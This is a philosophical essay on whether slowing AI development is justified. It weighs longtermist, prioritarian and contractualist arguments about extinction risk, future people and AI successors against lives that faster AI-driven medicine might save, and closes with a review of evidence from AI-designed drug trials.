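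Bostrom also thought it would be overconfident to put the chance that some living people would reach that future below about 1%. Ageing might become reversible in time for them to enjoy perhaps billions of years of excellent life. They would lose that chance if humanity went extinct or if they died of old age first. Living people would therefore have to balance safety against speed, while a total utilitarian should always put safety first.

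In 2026, Bostrom modelled where that balance lies and concluded that high risks are often worth taking. This is compatible with his 2003 ranking of safety far above speed, because he was answering a different question. In 2003 he mainly asked how to produce the most well-being among everyone who could ever live, while in 2026 he asked which launch date would be best for people who are already alive. Someone could accept both calculations and still not know when to launch, because they would have to decide how much people who might exist matter compared with those who do. Adding the two totals wouldn't settle this fairly, because the total for the future is so large that it would always determine the answer.

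### Extra weight for the badly off

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future, which they take to begin about a century from now. They compare AI safety with bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully aimed spending on AI safety would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points. If 100 trillion people are still to come, each $100 of that spending is worth as much as saving 100 lives. Their main estimate of the number of future people is ten billion times higher, which raises the figure to a trillion lives per $100.

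They add that prioritarians should reach the same conclusion, arguing briefly that people who dislike risk have even more reason to prevent catastrophes and that much the same is true of people who give priority to the worse off. The analogy is weaker than it looks. Someone who dislikes risk gives extra weight to outcomes in which the total is low, such as extinction, while a prioritarian gives it to people whose lives go badly. People who never exist don't have bad lives. If the future goes well, the people in it will be much better off than the patient or the woman in Niger, so benefits to them should count for less.

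With Adler's steep g, if future people were 100 times better off than people today, a benefit to one of them would count 10,000 times less than the same benefit to one of us. But 100 trillion people are about 12,000 times as many as are now alive, so a small benefit to each of them would still narrowly outweigh the same benefit to each of us. On the main estimate of the future population, future people would have to be about 11 million times better off than we are before the benefit to us counted for more.

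Giving priority to the worse off matters even less when the question is whether future people will live at all. Under the formula, a whole happy life adds more than a miserable one, though not proportionally more. A prioritarian could choose not to count people who would never exist, but that would mean adopting a person-affecting view, and Greaves and MacAskill agree that such a view makes a difference.

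So Greaves and MacAskill are more or less right about prioritarians, though the reason is the number of future people, not risk. Discounting future lives by 1% a year would be a much more modest change, but it would defeat their argument. A life a thousand years from now would then count about one twenty-thousandth as much as one today. They accept that their case depends on not discounting this way, and nearly all moral philosophers agree with them that we shouldn't.

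### Ten patients and a hundred million people

Prioritarians side with longtermists because both add up everyone's gains. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, asks what follows if we refuse to do this. In her example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who would otherwise die, or fund research on AI security. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. This would save 50 lives on average, so anyone who simply adds up lives would fund the research.

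If Arthur judges the choice ex ante, by each person's chances, helping the patients would take each of them from almost certain death to almost certain survival, while helping the 100 million would raise each person's chance of survival by only one in two million. If he compares their complaints one to one, as Scanlon's original test requires, he has to help the patients.

Some philosophers allow limited aggregation, in which smaller complaints can add up against a larger one if they are serious enough to be relevant to it. They might save ten people from paralysis rather than one from death. Curran tests whether tiny risks of death are relevant to near-certain death by asking what a person may refuse to do for someone else. In Curran's example, Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a road with poor visibility. If he crosses, a car might kill him, but the chance is very small, and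 it would be wrong to let the child choke for that reason. Curran concludes that the tiny risks to the 100 million aren't relevant to what the patients face, and so can't add up against it.

The longtermist may do better by judging ex post, which lets Arthur consider whoever would actually die. If each of the 100 million faced a separate risk, about 100 would die without the research and about 50 with it. The 50 people saved would have complaints as strong as the ten patients' and would outnumber them. But an AI catastrophe would kill either all 100 million or nobody. Curran therefore counts 100 million complaints about death and discounts each by 99.99995%, because the research has only a 0.00005% chance of preventing that death. Compared one to one with the patients' complaints, they are as weak as before. She thinks they can't be added together either, because Arthur would be letting ten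 people die while almost certain that he was saving no one.

A longtermist could object that one person's death is obviously relevant to another's, and that Arthur should discount the complaints by their probability only after deciding which are relevant. Curran replies with the example of a new flight path that would save many passengers time but expose the only inhabitant of a remote island to a tiny risk from falling planes. If we ignored probability when deciding what was relevant, the islander's possible death would rule out considering the passengers' convenience, and we could never accept the smallest risk of death to anyone for the sake of a lesser benefit.

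But Curran's argument also seems to count against some ordinary disaster prevention. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, she imagines a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing a city of 10 million. The government can make the city safe or treat one dying man, Donald, but not both. Her reasoning implies that it should treat Donald, which she admits is hard to accept. She replies that a government protects many places from many disasters, and can expect the whole programme to save lives even if no single project is likely to. She thinks longtermists can't say this of their own projects, because each does so little that they would need an impractical number of them. But she concedes that her reply would also let someone justify a useless project by adding it to a successful programme.

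Arthur's research makes very little difference to anyone's chances, and Curran says this is why the complaints are weak. A slowdown might do much more. If it lowered the risk of extinction by five percentage points, each person's complaint would be 100,000 times as strong as in Arthur's case. Curran doubts that we can be very confident of affecting the far future, but extinction is an exception because it is permanent. If everyone dies in 2035, nobody will be alive in 3035, so a large cut in the risk today also makes it considerably more likely that people will be alive then.

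Her argument is much stronger against the 160-year wait. After a century, the risk in that example would already have fallen to about five in a million. A contractualist couldn't ask a dying person to wait another 60 years to reduce it further.

### Can people who never exist complain?

For the sake of argument, Curran assumes that future people have complaints just as we do and that their number doesn't depend on our choice. But if an AI kills everyone, there won't be any future people. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why causing extinction might be wrong: it would prevent people from being born, end civilization and rational life, kill or hurt the people alive at the time, and traumatize them. She argues that a contractualist can appeal only to the last two, because nobody can object on behalf of civilization and a person who never exists has lost nothing.

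On this account, an AI that killed eight billion people would wrong each of them, but not the trillions who might have lived later. If everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity might end without anyone being wronged. A contractualist who agrees with Finneron-Burns has to justify a slowdown by its benefits to living people, such as the woman in Niger.

Future people still have claims if they will in fact exist. In her thesis, *What we owe to future people*, Finneron-Burns argues that contractualists can include them. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a badly made superintelligence might leave a large population in existence and determine how good or bad its members' lives were. Someone born in 2200 into a tyranny that AI had made permanent would have a very strong complaint against us.

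Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) go further in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, arguing that nothing in contractualism itself excludes the claims of people who might never exist. If they are right, the patient's claim has to be weighed against the claims of people who will never be born unless we slow AI. But it would then be hard to explain why a couple who decide against having a third child owe that child no justification.

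Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, takes a middle position on which future people have rights now, but weaker ones than ours. Suppose we can either protect people two thousand years from now from the worst effects of climate change or spend the money on trivial benefits for ourselves. Floris thinks choosing the trivial benefits would wrong those people even if a later generation repaired the damage in time. In Floris's view, they already have rights as "expected persons", meaning people who are sufficiently likely to exist.

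A well-known difficulty with this is that our policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so a different climate policy would have produced different people. Nobody born under the bad policy could say that the good one would have made her life better. Floris answers that we can fail to respect future people without knowing who they will be.

Floris argues that expected people have weaker rights because being an expected person matters only for the sake of being an actual one. When the stakes are equal, people alive now come first. If forced to choose, Floris would feed people who have long gone hungry rather than protect the climate. The long-term future is therefore one of our main moral priorities but not the main one.

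This would help the patient in any contest with one future person who had as much to lose. But Floris doesn't say how many weaker rights would outweigh the patient's, which is what the patient would most need to know. The argument for ranking the patient's right higher isn't very persuasive either. Hiding a bomb under a school hardly seems less wrong if the bomb will go off in a hundred years rather than next week, as long as there will be children in the building.

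### If AI inherits the future

In the 2025 essay whose comments produced the 1% figure for a worthwhile pause, Matthew Barnett argues against the usual longtermist assumption that an AI catastrophe would leave the future empty. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave nobody to settle the stars, but an AI that killed or displaced us could settle them itself. If AIs can be conscious, the galaxies might contain just as many good lives as Bostrom imagined, and a total utilitarian shouldn't care whether those lives are human.

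Barnett therefore thinks that people who use Bostrom's argument to support a delay are implicitly favoring their own species. Without that preference, only the interests of people now alive are left to consider, and Barnett suggests that these people should prefer faster AI development if they think the risk is below about 15%.

Not all longtermists can reply that only humans count. Greaves and MacAskill explicitly include in "humanity" any non-biological descendants who matter morally at least as much as we do. One commenter on Barnett's essay objected instead that AIs probably wouldn't care about what we care about, so a universe they controlled would be worse by our standards. Barnett asked whose standards those were, given how much people disagree, and said that with so little evidence, an AI civilization could as easily be better than ours as worse.

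But a total utilitarian who is completely unsure about this still has a reason to wait. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AIs would feel nothing and a 90% chance that their civilization would be as good as ours. A takeover would then lose a tenth of the future's value on average, and reducing the risk of one by a percentage point would be worth a delay of a million years instead of 10 million. Barnett could answer that the AIs might also be far happier than we are. That is a reason to find out before letting them take over, because a century of study would use up only a ten-millionth of a billion-year future, and a takeover by the wrong successors might be permanent. This argument requires no preference for humans, though Barnett is right that people who want a delay rarely spell it out.

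People may want to preserve something other than the human species. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason. Many of us would say that humanity had not survived, even though *Homo sapiens* had. If humanity consists in what people can do, such as reasoning, making art and discovering things, it could continue without any humans. That fits Barnett's argument quite well, as long as the AIs would really do those things and enjoy doing them.

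Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, considers a hard case for anyone who wants humans to survive. Suppose we knew that AIs were conscious, and that the resources needed for one happy human could support ten AIs, each with 100 times as much well-being. Utilitarians would have to approve of replacing us, and so would ordinary prioritarians. If g, the function prioritarians use to convert well-being into moral value, were a square root, each AI would count only 10 times as much as the human it replaced, but ten of them would still count as much as 100 humans.

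Hong's solution is to apply g to the total well-being of each group, rather than to each individual:

value of an outcome = g(total well-being of humans) + g(total well-being of AIs)

More well-being for an already very happy group then adds less and less value, so at some point it does more good to keep some humans. If AIs turn resources into well-being a thousand times as efficiently as humans do, humans get 0.1% of the resources under a square-root g and half under a logarithmic g, with AIs getting the rest. Hong also holds that creating a new happy group doesn't in itself make the world better, so we would have no duty to create these AIs.

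The formula depends heavily on what counts as a group, and Hong doesn't offer a full theory of that. It can also favor the wrong people. Suppose there are a few extremely fortunate royals and a population with lives barely worth living, but so large that its total well-being is higher. The royals then count as the worse-off group, and adding one more royal could be better than doubling everyone else's well-being. Hong suggests that measuring a group's well-being differently might avoid this result, but is also prepared to accept it for the sake of human survival.

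It would be strange for anyone to accept that out of concern for the worst off. Group prioritarianism would also do little for the patient. It gives humanity a claim to survive alongside happier beings, but her death would hardly change humanity's total well-being, so her interests would count for almost nothing in deciding how long everyone else should wait.

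## Whether fairness is judged by people's chances or by how their lives turn out

The prioritarian and contractualist objections to slowing AI can both reverse depending on whether we judge a slowdown ex ante, by people's chances, or ex post, by how their lives turn out. If a slowdown takes away a patient's 20% chance of gaining 30 years from a cure, her ex ante loss is six expected years, but ex post she loses either all 30 years or nothing.

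### An old woman and a child

Suppose a woman of 80 has one year left to live and a girl of 10 has 70 years left. A successful launch of superintelligence would let anyone then alive live to 120, and a failed one would kill everyone. Launching now carries a 20% risk of failure. Waiting five years would cut the risk to 10%, but the woman would die before the launch.

| | Chance | Woman's lifespan | Girl's lifespan |
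|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now and succeed | 80% | 120 | 120 |
| Launch now and fail | 20% | 80 | 10 |
| Wait and succeed | 90% | 81 | 120 |
| Wait and fail | 10% | 81 | 15 |

On average, launching now gives the woman 112 years and the girl 98, while waiting gives them 81 and 109.5. Anyone who cares only about the total should launch, since launching gives 210 years and waiting gives 190.5.

Prioritarians use the function g to make an extra year count for more in a shorter life, but they disagree about when to apply it. An ex ante prioritarian works out each person's average lifespan and then applies g. An ex post prioritarian applies g to each lifespan that might result and then takes the average. For a launch now, the two calculations are:

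ex ante value = g(112) + g(98)

ex post value = 0.8 × [g(120) + g(120)] + 0.2 × [g(80) + g(10)]

| | Launch now | Wait five years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, g(x) = −1/x | −0.0191 | −0.0215 | Launch |
| Ex post, g(x) = −1/x | −0.0358 | −0.0265 | Wait |
| Ex post, g(x) = ln x | 8.997 | 8.974 | Launch, narrowly |

With g(x) = −1/x, a year added to a life of 10 years counts 64 times as much as a year added to a life of 80. This is strong priority for the worse off, though no stronger than Adler used for government safety rules. The priority makes little difference ex ante, because the girl's 20% chance of dying at 10 is averaged into an expected lifespan of 98 years, and someone who expects 98 years isn't badly off. Ex post, that chance accounts for more than half of the launch's negative score. The worst-off person in any of the four outcomes is the girl who dies at 10, and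 only waiting ensures that she doesn't.

With a logarithm, a year added to the 10-year life counts only eight times as much as one added to the 80-year life. That is not quite enough to outweigh the 39 extra years the woman would probably get. A logarithm gives someone with half another person's lifespan twice as much weight, and 2.2 times as much would be enough to favor waiting.

### Gambling with someone else's life

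The main argument against judging ex post is that it can go against the interests of everyone affected. In *Equality versus Priority*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve describe a parent who must move house before knowing whether a teenage daughter, Cathy, will develop a disability, which has a 50% chance of happening. The city has better treatment, and would give her a well-being of 60 if she stays healthy and 39 if she doesn't. The suburb would give her 70 or 30. The suburb is slightly better for her on average, by 50 to 49.5, but an ex post prioritarian would choose the city, because nine points matter more to a badly off Cathy than ten points to a well-off one. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the parent may choose the suburb, because nobody else's interests are at stake and it seems wrong to treat Cathy's two possible futures as if they were two children competing for help.

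The same objection applies to superintelligence. Suppose everyone in the world is 10 years old and would live to 80 without it. Launching now would raise their average lifespan at any risk below 36%. An ex post prioritarian who used the function −1/x would refuse any risk above 4.5%, even though a launch would improve every child's prospects at risks between 4.5% and 36%.

But judging ex ante has an awkward result too. Suppose the parent has two children, Frank and Gwyneth, and knows that exactly one of them will develop the disability. The suburb still gives each child slightly better prospects, but it also guarantees that one child will end up with 30 instead of 39 so that the other can have 70 instead of 60. An ex ante prioritarian would move to the suburb, but would choose the city after learning which child will be disabled, whichever child it is. It is odd to let a decision depend on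 not knowing a fact that couldn't change what we ought to do. This is a good reason to apply g ex post, as Adler does.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve also think the parent of two should choose the city. They conclude that prioritarianism is mistaken either way and prefer a form of egalitarianism. That view can treat the two families differently because only Frank and Gwyneth have competing claims.

Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, answers an earlier version of their argument, from Otsuka and Voorhoeve's *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009). Applied to these children, his reply is that Frank's situation is, from his own point of view, exactly like Cathy's, because he has the same chance of disability as she does and the same prospects in either place. Parfit's challenge is to explain why Cathy can't complain if Frank can when he turns out to be disabled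 and his parent chose the suburb. Otsuka (2012), in *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, responds that the cases differ in what the parent can know. He holds that averages are a fair guide when we have nothing better, but that when we can tell that someone will certainly lose, we should take that into account.

Parfit also thinks we should be more careful with other people's lives than they might be with their own. A doctor whose patient is unconscious may choose the treatment that protects against the worst result, even if another treatment is slightly better on average. If the patient is awake and prefers the riskier treatment, the doctor should respect that. This makes it look more reasonable to refuse to launch in the world of 10-year-olds, who are too young to accept such a risk for themselves.

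Parfit himself proposes giving priority both to people whose prospects are worst and to people whose lives turn out worst. In the case of the woman of 80 and the girl of 10, these two priorities conflict. Waiting leaves the woman with the worst prospects, 81 years, while launching risks the worst outcome, the girl's death at 10. Parfit doesn't say how to balance the two. With −1/x, waiting is better unless prospects count about four times as much as outcomes.

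### A million patients

Contractualists also have to choose between judging by chances (ex ante) and by outcomes (ex post), but for them judging ex post can favor speed. The example of the old woman and the girl doesn't show this very well. Ex ante, the woman has the stronger complaint, since she loses 31 years if we wait and the girl loses 11.5 if we launch. Ex post, the girl could lose as many as 110 years, but 20% of 110 is only 22, so the girl has the stronger complaint only if we don't discount it for the chance that the launch succeeds.

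The choice between judging by chances and judging by outcomes matters much more when nobody knows who will lose. Suppose a million patients have a year to live, and AI would give 10,000 of them another 30 years, but nobody knows which ones. Delaying AI by a year would let all million die, but would cut everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe by two percentage points. Ex ante, each patient loses a 1% chance of 30 years, or 0.3 expected years, from the delay. A healthy young man with 60 years left gains 2% of them, or 1.2 expected years. His complaint against going ahead is stronger than any patient's complaint against waiting, so a contractualist who judges by chances can accept the delay.

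Judged ex post, about 10,000 patients lose 30 years each. A contractualist looking ahead to this outcome can count one patient's complaint almost in full, discounting it only for the chance that AI would have killed her anyway. Her complaint is far stronger than the young man's complaint about 1.2 years, so on this view the delay is unjustified.

Looking ahead doesn't strengthen his complaint in the same way. As in Curran's example, an AI catastrophe would kill either everyone or nobody, so we still have to discount his complaint by how unlikely the delay is to save him.

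### Vaccines and missiles

Scanlon originally judged principles ex post, by how people's lives turn out. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, points out that this makes it hard to justify the risks that most public policy creates. Fried (2011), in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?*, argues that principles that refuse to add up people's losses would "rule out all action" if we applied them to ordinary risky conduct. James recommends judging principles ex ante instead, by people's chances, though he acknowledges the worry that this could turn contractualism into ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

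*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) uses a vaccine example that shows why ex ante judgment is attractive. A disease will make all 40 million Californians limp for two months. A vaccine would prevent this, but has a one in four million chance of killing each person who gets it. That is far lower than an American's lifetime chance of being struck by lightning, about one in 180,000, so it makes sense for each person to want the vaccine. But it will kill about ten people. Compared one to one, the complaint of someone who dies is much stronger than that of someone who limps, so an ex post contractualist would seemingly have to forbid the vaccine.

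Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view with an argument that Steuwer sets out step by step. If only one person needed the vaccine, we should give it to her, because it is in her interest. If a second person is in the same position and there is enough for both, we should give it to him too. We can keep adding people, and no conflict between them ever gives us a reason to stop.

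Critics reply that people want the vaccine only because they don't know whom it would harm. If the danger comes from a lethal allergy, a guardian who knew that a child had the allergy would refuse. These critics argue that since we know some child has it, we shouldn't rely on what everyone would accept in ignorance.

The hardest case for the ex ante view is the problem of statistical lives. One missile is about to kill Bob, who is alone in a field. Another will kill 1,000 people in large cities, but nobody knows which 1,000. We can stop only one. If a billion people live in those cities, each has a one in a million chance of being killed, so nobody there has a complaint nearly as strong as Bob's. An ex ante contractualist who compares complaints one to one therefore has to save Bob, though almost everyone else would save the 1,000.

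Defenders of the ex ante view usually say that individual complaints are only one of the things that matter, and that numbers can matter too. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, examines the conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk, and concludes that ex ante contractualism may not provide a complete ethics of risk. The ex ante view also makes it hard to explain why we should help people after they are harmed, because if we owed them only good odds, we owe them nothing more. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the view fails to support compensation for people harmed by risky but useful activities.

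### The doomed and the luckless

Steuwer defends a version of the ex ante view that depends on real chances rather than on what we know. He borrows two cases from Otsuka in which the government must stop a deadly pathogen, and can do so either in a way that makes Bob Johnson, a Florida man, lose his leg or in a way that kills one Californian. In the first case, the government would kill the Californian by releasing dust that is deadly only to the one person in the state with a particular genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that person is, but they already have the predisposition and are certain to die if the dust is released. Steuwer counts this person's complaint in full, and would let Bob lose his leg. In the second case, a giant roulette wheel would pick the victim at random. No Californian faces more than a one in 40 million chance of death, so Steuwer would save Bob's leg.

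Steuwer thinks it matters that the person with the predisposition is doomed while the wheel's victim is merely unlucky, because we can tell the unlucky victim that she had a very good chance of escaping. In a wartime story that may not be true, pilots at one base had only a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Sending half of them on one-way flights and sparing the rest would have doubled the survival rate, but the plan was rejected. Steuwer thinks this was because it would have doomed half the pilots instead of giving every pilot a chance.

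On this view, it matters whether someone has already programmed the second missile's target. If so, the 1,000 victims will die unless we help, and we should save them. If the missile will pick a target at random, we should save Bob first. Steuwer accepts that ignoring larger numbers can have terrible results, and allows an exception when enough lives are at stake, much as most people would allow someone to violate a right to prevent a disaster. But the view depends heavily on this exception to be acceptable.

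### Does anyone know whom AI would save?

The lives that faster AI would save are mostly statistical, because nobody knows whom it would rescue. A dying patient is an identified life only in the sense that her doctors know her name and what will kill her. Someone whose cure is nearly ready would be an exception, but the closer a treatment is to reaching her, the less likely it is to depend on AI that nobody has built yet.

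In Steuwer's terms, the patients are partly doomed and partly luckless. Suppose a woman's tumor has a weakness that AI would be certain to find this year. She is already a definite person, so her complaint against a slowdown counts in full, even though no doctor could identify her. But which cures come first also depends on what researchers try, what companies fund and how experiments turn out. Steuwer treats such events as matters of real chance, even if physics is deterministic, because nobody could predict them from facts about people and their choices. Her complaint is weaker to the extent that her cure depends on these events. It is still stronger than on Frick's view, which discounts it for everything we don't know about her.

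People might not find out later, either. Steuwer argues that if the government never spins the roulette wheel, there is no fact about who would have died. In the same way, there may be no fact about which patients AI would have saved if nobody had slowed it. Patients' families couldn't know whether they had lost someone to the slowdown or to the disease alone. That makes the deaths easier for a government to ignore, even though there are just as many of them.

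### When small risks add up

Much of the trouble comes from comparing people's complaints one at a time. Scanlon later said that the part of his book on aggregation "seemed to me least satisfactory" (quoted in Zhang 2024, *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*). Limited aggregation is a compromise that lets smaller claims add up against a larger one only if they are relevant to it. In Alex Voorhoeve's version, from "How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?" (2014), a claim is relevant if the person who has it could permissibly put it ahead of the other person's. The football fans' claims aren't relevant to Jones's, because no fan could permissibly put their own claim ahead of his.

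Curran used a similar test to argue that a one in two million risk of death isn't relevant to a dying patient's claim, but a larger risk could be. If the young man could save a dying patient only by taking a 1% risk of being killed, most people would let him refuse, since a healthy young adult in a rich country faces that much risk of death over about 14 years. So a delay that cuts everyone's risk by two percentage points gives everyone a relevant claim. In the example with a million patients, the delay would save 164 million lives on average and lead to 10,000 deaths. It is then justified even if we judge it ex post and count each of those deaths in full.

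If the delay cut the risk by only one in a million, it would still save 8,200 lives on average. But the young man couldn't refuse to run such a small risk to save someone's life. The 8.2 billion tiny claims would therefore count for nothing against the claim of even one patient whom AI was certain to save.

The line between relevant and irrelevant risks must fall somewhere between those two figures, and any exact place for it looks arbitrary. One could avoid drawing a line by saying that any risk of death, however small, is relevant to a death. Steuwer objects that this would give small risks too much importance. If watching football is never relevant to a risk of death, we would have to stop a million people from seeing the World Cup to spare one person a one in 40 million risk.

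Under limited aggregation, the verdict on a slowdown can also depend on whether we judge it all at once or in stages. Suppose a government imposes 500 short waits, each of which lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. A single wait may help each person too little for their claim to count against a dying patient's, but together the waits lower the risk by five points. Steuwer raises a similar problem for the ex post view, using the example of a chemical that would save every Californian's little finger but give each person a one in 40 million risk of death. If the state released it, someone would probably die, and an ex post contractualist would object. If each county decided separately, a county of 450,000 people would have only about a 1% chance of a death, and the same contractualist might allow the release in every county.

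Judging the 500 waits together seems better, since they affect people the same way however a government divides them up. But then the government also has to count everyone who dies during any of them.

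## How many lives delay would cost, and whether the gains would reach the poorest

Nobody knows how many people would die during such waits who would otherwise have lived. The examples so far have assumed an answer, such as a 20% chance of a cure for one patient or 10,000 rescues among a million. A real estimate has to start from diseases and how people treat them. It also needs one more link than the earlier formula for the toll, because a cure saves only the patients it reaches:

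lives lost = deaths a year × share AI would make curable × years by which cures slip × share of patients reached

The same chain works for a single disease or for all deaths together.

Delaying AI by a year postpones cures by less than a year, because ordinary research continues in the meantime. Suppose a cure is 50 years of ordinary research away and AI makes research ten times as fast. Without a delay, the cure arrives in 5 years. With a year's delay, scientists complete one year of the research without AI, and the remaining 49 years' worth takes 4.9 years with AI. The cure then arrives after 5.9 years, which is 0.9 years later. If AI made research only 1.25 times as fast, the delay would postpone the cure by 0.2 years, from 40 years to 40.2. In general, if AI makes research k times as fast, a year's delay postpones cures by (1 − 1/k) years.

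| Link | Low | High | Lives lost if only this link is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year | 62 million | 62 million | 250,000 |
| Share AI would make curable | 10% | 80% | 2 million |
| Years by which cures slip | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 million |
| Share of patients reached | 20% | 80% | 1 million |
| Lives lost to a year's delay | 250,000 | 36 million | |

The high total is 144 times the low one. The share of deaths that AI would make curable contributes most to this gap, accounting for a factor of eight. All of these figures except the number of deaths are rough judgments. The low figure for reach is about what we would get if new treatments helped only people in rich countries, where roughly a fifth of the world's deaths occur.

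If only people now alive count, and each life counts equally, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.003 percentage points on the low assumptions, or 0.44 points on the high ones. The earlier figure of 0.75 points is higher because it assumed that AI would save everyone who dies in a year, which is well above the number saved even on the high assumptions.

The time a cure takes to arrive also affects who has a complaint against delay. If a cure would take five years even without a slowdown, a patient with one year to live will die either way, and many of the people who would lose by the delay feel well today. A slowdown can deprive even the ten-year-old with a year to live of a cure only if it would otherwise have reached her within that year.

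### Fifty years of medicine in five

The high figure for curable deaths is broadly consistent with Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which explains why he forecasts that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. That period begins once there is AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies. Amodei imagines this AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs robots and people to carry them out, and invents new methods, rather than as a tool for analyzing data.

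Amodei thinks that more than half of the progress in biology comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or change living things. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large number of very able researchers could work on many at once. Amodei guesses that such researchers could make discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

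He expects deaths from cancer to fall by 95% or more, and doctors to be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases. He also thinks Alzheimer's disease will become preventable, though the damage in people who already have it may be very hard to reverse. He doesn't expect a hundred years of progress in one year, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He admits he has no rigorous method for making these predictions.

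CRISPR shows that a shortage of ideas can hold back medicine, but also how long it takes to turn an idea into a treatment. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could use it to edit DNA, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it, for sickle cell disease, in late 2023. The treatment costs about $2.2 million per patient in the United States, while most babies with sickle cell disease are born in sub-Saharan Africa.

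### What the drug trials show so far

The best test of AI-designed medicine to date is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. This disease scars the lungs, mostly in older people, and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine (2026), which is developing the drug, used one AI system to choose a protein to block and another to design a molecule that blocks it. Insilico's researchers report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that they took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to nominating a drug candidate. A review, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, puts the usual time at three to five years.

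In the phase 2a trial, which Insilico's team published in 2025, 71 patients in China took either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could forcefully breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 mL on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL on the placebo. Doctors consider a change of about 80 mL large enough to matter to patients. The result is encouraging, but the patients were split among four groups, so no more than about 20 can have taken the highest dose. The trial mainly tested safety, and 12 weeks is too short to learn whether patients live longer on the drug.

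A larger trial began treating patients in September 2026. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), it will treat about 320 patients for a year each, and its main results should arrive in October 2029. Someone diagnosed with the disease in September 2026 would have roughly an even chance of dying before those results arrive. AI shortened the search for the drug by one and a half to three and a half years, but each patient still has to spend a year in the trial.

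Most drugs fail in clinical trials. According to US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures given by AIAIAI.FYI, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, which mainly tests safety. About 33% of those pass phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works, and 25–30% of the remainder pass phase 3, which tests it on many more people. About 6% pass all three. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that AI-discovered drugs have done better than others in phase 1, but that the advantage may not last. If all AI-discovered drugs passed phase 1 but did no better than others in phases 2 and 3, about 9% would pass all three. One AI-discovered candidate for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get beyond an early trial.

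No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. AJMC (2026) reports that in phase 3 trials it cleared patients' skin at rates that had historically required injections. But psoriasis rarely kills, and calling zasocitinib an AI drug exaggerates AI's role. Its discoverers found it in 2020 by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation, and their head of research says that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

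These drugs came from much narrower systems than Amodei's virtual biologist, so none of this refutes him. He also has a good explanation for why trials are slow. Most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients and much time to distinguish a small benefit from chance. If a drug stopped lung fibrosis altogether, a few dozen patients might be enough to show it. Regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks a very effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year.

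Even so, AI would have to find a cure within about a year to help a patient with two years to live, and the cure would have to be good enough to pass its trials in the year after. It would also have to work for someone already very ill. Of the chances considered earlier, 5% looks more plausible than 20% for most such patients. At 5%, a healthy young man's complaint about a five-point increase in the risk of catastrophe was stronger than the patient's.

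### Ideas waiting for a laboratory

Slow trials alone don't reduce the harm from delaying AI. If every drug takes four years to test, a drug that AI discovers a year late still reaches patients a year late. The harm is smaller only if ideas are already waiting to be tested. If laboratories can test 100 ideas a year and have 300 waiting, losing a year's worth of new ideas would make no difference for three years, unless the new ideas would have been better than those already waiting.

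Some evidence suggests that a backlog of untested ideas is growing. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Computational work has become faster, and the bottleneck has moved to physical experiments and checking results. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, draws the same contrast from the survey. In *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Google DeepMind, which helped run the survey, calls testing the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders.

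If AI lets a scientist finish 40 hours of work in 33, research goes about 1.2 times as fast. By the formula above, a year without that help would delay cures by about two months, close to the low figure in the table. The real delay might be smaller, since most of the hours saved would not have been spent growing cells or waiting for patients to respond. But this estimate is based on people using today's AI as an assistant, so we can infer little from it about AI that could run the whole laboratory.

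Scientists expect much more. In *Science at the Frontier*, a study from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 98% of the academic ChatGPT users who answered their survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. As EconoTimes (2026) points out, the 250 respondents were imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI, so they were reporting their hopes rather than any acceleration they had seen.

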